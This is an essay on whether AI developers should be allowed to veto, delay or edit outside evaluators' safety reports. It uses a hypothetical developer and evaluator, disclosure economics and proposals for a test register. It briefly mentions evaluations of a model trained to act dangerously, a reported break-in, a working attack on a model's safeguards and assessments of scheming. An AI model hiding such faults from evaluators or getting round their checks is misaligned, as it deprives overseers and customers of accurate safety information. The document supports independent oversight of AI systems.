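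Evaluators make mistakes, especially when they hurry. METR and Redwood Research had so much material on the Hugging Face break-in that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", Mother Jones reported. His colleague Alex Mallen told NPR that it is very difficult to know how far a test's results apply outside its settings. Halden could lose customers within hours of a false alarm, and few of them may notice a correction a month later.

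Halden should therefore see a draft and have time to answer it. OpenAI went further in 2025, giving confidentiality and factual accuracy as its two reasons for requiring its approval of publications. But a developer can get a mistake corrected without a veto. If Halden proves that Fenwick misread a log, Fenwick has good reason to fix the report. If they still disagree, the report can include both views.

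Before releasing gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, OpenAI trained a version to behave as dangerously as possible and asked outsiders to review the method. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations. OpenAI changed its method in response to the reviews, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. METR still needed OpenAI's approval for its own post about the review.

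A developer's comments can soften a report even when the evaluator is free to ignore them. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. They said OpenAI's review had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers could judge such changes better if evaluators published the comments or an earlier draft, with any confidential material removed.

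### Biased evaluators

Suppose Fenwick's lead tester is discussing a job with Halden's main competitor. She might interpret doubtful results harshly, or take a useful detail about Halden's model to her new job. METR reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest, but a disclosure published with a damaging report would do little to reassure Halden, which would much rather object before she starts testing.

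A veto over testers, however, removes only bias against the developer. Halden will object to a tester who hopes to join its competitor, but it has no reason to object to one who hopes to join Halden. Even if every objection were justified, the remaining testers would tend to favour the developer. Halden might also reject a tester for being good at finding faults and claim that the tester was biased.

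It would be fairer to let Halden state its reasons to someone else, who would also check evaluators for ties to Halden. That check could exclude a few specialists who are hard to replace. If one is indispensable, a second evaluator could repeat the parts of the test that depend on her judgement, but this would take more time and give another team access to the model.

### Would developers refuse to take part?

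Outside the EU, a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can usually refuse to be evaluated. Supporters of blocking rights can argue that a limited evaluation is better than none, and evaluators have made concessions for that reason. In its joint assessment of four developers, METR let companies withdraw without an announcement and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them.

The same project weakens the argument, because all four developers took part without a right to approve the report. Developers' demands can also change quickly. Reuters' sources said that on 5 October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators publish, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

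Developers can evidently do without some vetoes, but they might not agree to give up all of them, so evaluators who insist on full control may be invited to fewer evaluations.

Accepting every condition a developer sets also has drawbacks. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A narrow test can do more harm than no test if customers mistake it for a thorough one. Once a law requires developers to take part, they are much less able to win conditions by threatening to refuse.

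### Judging one's own case

The main objection to a developer's veto is that nobody should judge their own case. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, OpenAI answered that it reported outsiders' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". OpenAI publishes these documents about its own new models, so it decided what was possible and relevant. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the three safety researchers OpenAI later dismissed argue that its November terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants to hide.

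Even an honest developer may be biased about what to withhold. An engineer who has spent a year on a model may sincerely believe that a damaging passage in an evaluation reveals more confidential information than a flattering one.

Halden could reply that nobody else knows which details would help a competitor. That is often true, and it justifies hearing Halden's explanation but not letting Halden decide, just as a judge hears witnesses who know more about the facts but still makes the ruling.

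The objection applies to evaluators as well. If Halden claims that Fenwick misread its logs and Fenwick alone decides whether it did, Fenwick is judging its own work. The principle therefore supports a neutral third party more than complete control by the evaluator. Hardly anyone outside the EU holds that neutral role in AI.

### When a delay lasts too long

Suppose Halden replaces its main model every 26 weeks, and Fenwick finishes its report on the day a model is released. If Halden delays publication by 30 business days, the most that the EU's Code of Practice normally allows, customers still have the report for 20 of the 26 weeks. A 90-day delay leaves them about 13 weeks. By the end of a one-year delay, Halden will have replaced the model twice.

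A hospital deciding whether to buy a model can't use a report on it that arrives a year later. If the result was meant to inform the decision to release the model, even a week's delay can be too long. Halden can fairly point out that a late report still has some value, because new models often share the faults of old ones and researchers can reuse the method.

A deadline should therefore depend on the decision the report is meant to inform. It should also cover the whole review, or Halden could restart the review period with each new objection.

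### Why silence might give a bad result away

Selective publication can mislead readers, but economists have argued that readers should be able to allow for it. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) study sellers who know more about a product than its buyers do. In Milgrom's model, buyers assume that anything a salesman withholds is unfavourable.

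Suppose evaluators have scored five developers' models at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 for safety. The developers can't lie about their scores, but they can keep them secret.

1. If nobody publishes, customers assume that each model is average, which is 60. The developers with 80 and 100 gain by publishing.
2. Customers now know that the three silent models average 40, so the developer with 60 publishes too.
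3. The last two average 30, so the developer with 40 publishes.
4. Only the model with 20 is left, and its developer's silence reveals the score.

Economists call this unravelling. If it worked perfectly, a veto would hide nothing, but it requires customers to know that a score exists. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* identifies as a key assumption that buyers know a seller is withholding information. If some silent developers never had a test, customers can't tell which ones are withholding bad results. Publishing must also have few drawbacks for the developer, who may withhold even a report with a good score because it contains a trade secret.

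Customers also have to recognize that silence may mean bad news, and many people don't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes an experimental game in which one player held private information and chose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. AI customers rarely get such feedback, because they seldom find out what a suppressed report contained.

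### What a missing report means

A hypothetical example shows how important it is to know that a test took place. Suppose that one model in five has a serious fault, and that tests detect 80 percent of the faults but also wrongly flag 10 percent of the sound models. Suppose also that developers suppress half of the adverse reports, whether or not they are correct, and publish all the favourable ones.

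In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 200 are faulty and 800 are sound. If evaluators test them all, they write adverse reports on 160 faulty models and 80 sound ones. Developers suppress half the adverse reports in each group, which leaves 80 faulty models and 40 sound ones without a report. A customer who knows that every model was tested can work out that a model without a report has an 80 in 120, or 67 percent, chance of being faulty.

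Now suppose evaluators test only a random half of the models, and customers don't know which half. The 500 untested models include 100 that are faulty and 400 that are sound. Among the tested models, developers suppress the reports on 40 faulty and 20 sound ones. Altogether, 560 models have no report, and 140 of them, or 25 percent, are faulty.

| What a customer sees | All tested: faulty / sound | Chance of a fault | Half tested: faulty / sound | Chance of a fault |
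|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse report | 80 / 40 | 67% | 40 / 20 | 67% |
| Favourable report | 40 / 720 | 5% | 20 / 360 | 5% |
| No report | 80 / 40 | 67% | 140 / 420 | 25% |

If every model is tested, customers who reason correctly will treat a missing report as an adverse one, so Halden gains nothing from suppressing an adverse report. If half are untested, suppression cuts the apparent chance of a fault from 67 to 25 percent, only slightly above the 20 percent for a model about which customers know nothing. Even if developers suppressed every adverse report, a missing report would mean only a 29 percent chance of a fault.

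Even a few untested models make a missing report a weaker sign of a fault. If one model in ten is untested, a model without a report has a 44 percent chance of having a fault. Developers whose models were never tested also suffer, because customers suspect these developers of hiding something.

A public register of tests, like the one for drug trials, would let customers distinguish models that were tested but have no published result from models that were never tested. In the half-tested case, customers would see that 60 of the 560 models with no published result had been tested and 500 had not. Each of the 60 would have a 67 percent chance of a fault, compared with 20 percent for each of the 500.

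The register would also need to record why a report is missing, because the developer is not always responsible. For example, the entry for Claude Opus 4.6 in Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a public list of its assessments, records only that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. Suppose that evaluators had registered tests of 60 more of the untested models but run out of time. If the register didn't give reasons, customers would see 120 registered models with no report, and the chance that any given one had a fault would be only 43 percent.

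A duty to publish every result can also discourage testing. Suppose tests are perfect, and customers would pay $100 for a model they know is sound and nothing for one they know is faulty. If one model in five is faulty, an untested model is worth $80. If Halden must publish any result, testing gives it a four in five chance of $100, which also averages $80, so Halden gains nothing from the test and still has to pay for it.

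Developers earn more by testing if they can hide bad results. Suppose that half of them test and hide every bad result. A third of the models with no published result are then faulty, so customers pay about $67 for one of these models. A developer that tests earns about $93 on average, compared with $67 for one that doesn't. This is the best economic argument for letting developers keep results private, but some customers would pay $67 for a model that its developer knows is worthless. Requiring developers to test and to publish the results would preserve the incentive to test without allowing them to hide bad results.

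### Protecting an interest without a veto

Other measures can protect most of the interests behind a blocking right. Suppose an evaluator, Fenwick, sends a draft report to a developer, Halden. Halden wants to remove a training method, a working attack on the model's safeguards, and the conclusion that the model can break into company networks.

Under a rule of fixed grounds, Halden could object only for reasons on a short list, such as trade secrets, personal data and details that would help an attacker. Halden could then keep its training method and the details of the attack confidential, but couldn't object just to protect its reputation. But terms such as "trade secret" can be interpreted broadly, and a list written today may leave out a danger nobody has foreseen. Halden should have to say which ground applies to each passage it objects to, so that it can't mark a whole chapter confidential.

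A deadline of ten business days would give Halden until 15 March to object. This would address the complaint that a delay can last longer than a model is in use, but the deadline might pass before Halden had repaired the weakness. Fenwick could then publish everything except the attack, which it would withhold until the repair. A small developer might also struggle to review a 100-page report in two weeks.

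A neutral decider would keep both Halden and Fenwick from judging their own case, and could also rule on complaints about biased testers. If the decider had five business days to rule, the dispute would end by 22 March. This design is the most expensive, because the decider needs technical expertise, security clearance and an income that depends on neither side. It also gives one more person access to the secrets.

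The rules should specify what happens if whoever decides the dispute misses the deadline. Fenwick should leave out the disputed technical details for the time being, because it can add a passage later but cannot withdraw a secret once it is published. It should still publish its conclusion on time, so that Halden cannot delay a warning to customers who may rely on the model in the meantime.

A right to disclose Halden's objections, like Apollo's right to report redactions at OpenAI, would address the argument about selective silence and take almost no effort to administer. But describing a gap precisely enough to inform readers can reveal what was withheld.

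A published reply would let Halden respond to the finding without being able to change it. This would be most useful if Halden disputed an interpretation. But Halden may have hundreds of engineers and lawyers, and Fenwick, with eight staff, could struggle to answer them. A length limit and a date for Fenwick's response would keep the exchange manageable, though readers without technical knowledge may still not know whom to believe.

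Halden and Fenwick could also give the full report to a regulator. This would protect trade secrets from competitors while letting the regulator check the redacted evidence. It would work only if the regulator had specialists to read the report, kept it secure and was willing to act on it. A regulator can stay silent for political reasons, as CAISI's pause in publication suggests. The regulator should therefore have to state publicly, by a fixed date, whether the full evidence supports Fenwick's conclusion.

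None of these designs addresses the threat of refusal, and each gives a reluctant developer another reason to refuse. Large customers could help without waiting for a law. If hospitals and banks bought only models with a registered test and a report on these terms, Halden would lose sales by refusing. They would have to act together, because a single hospital that insisted might have to do without the best model.
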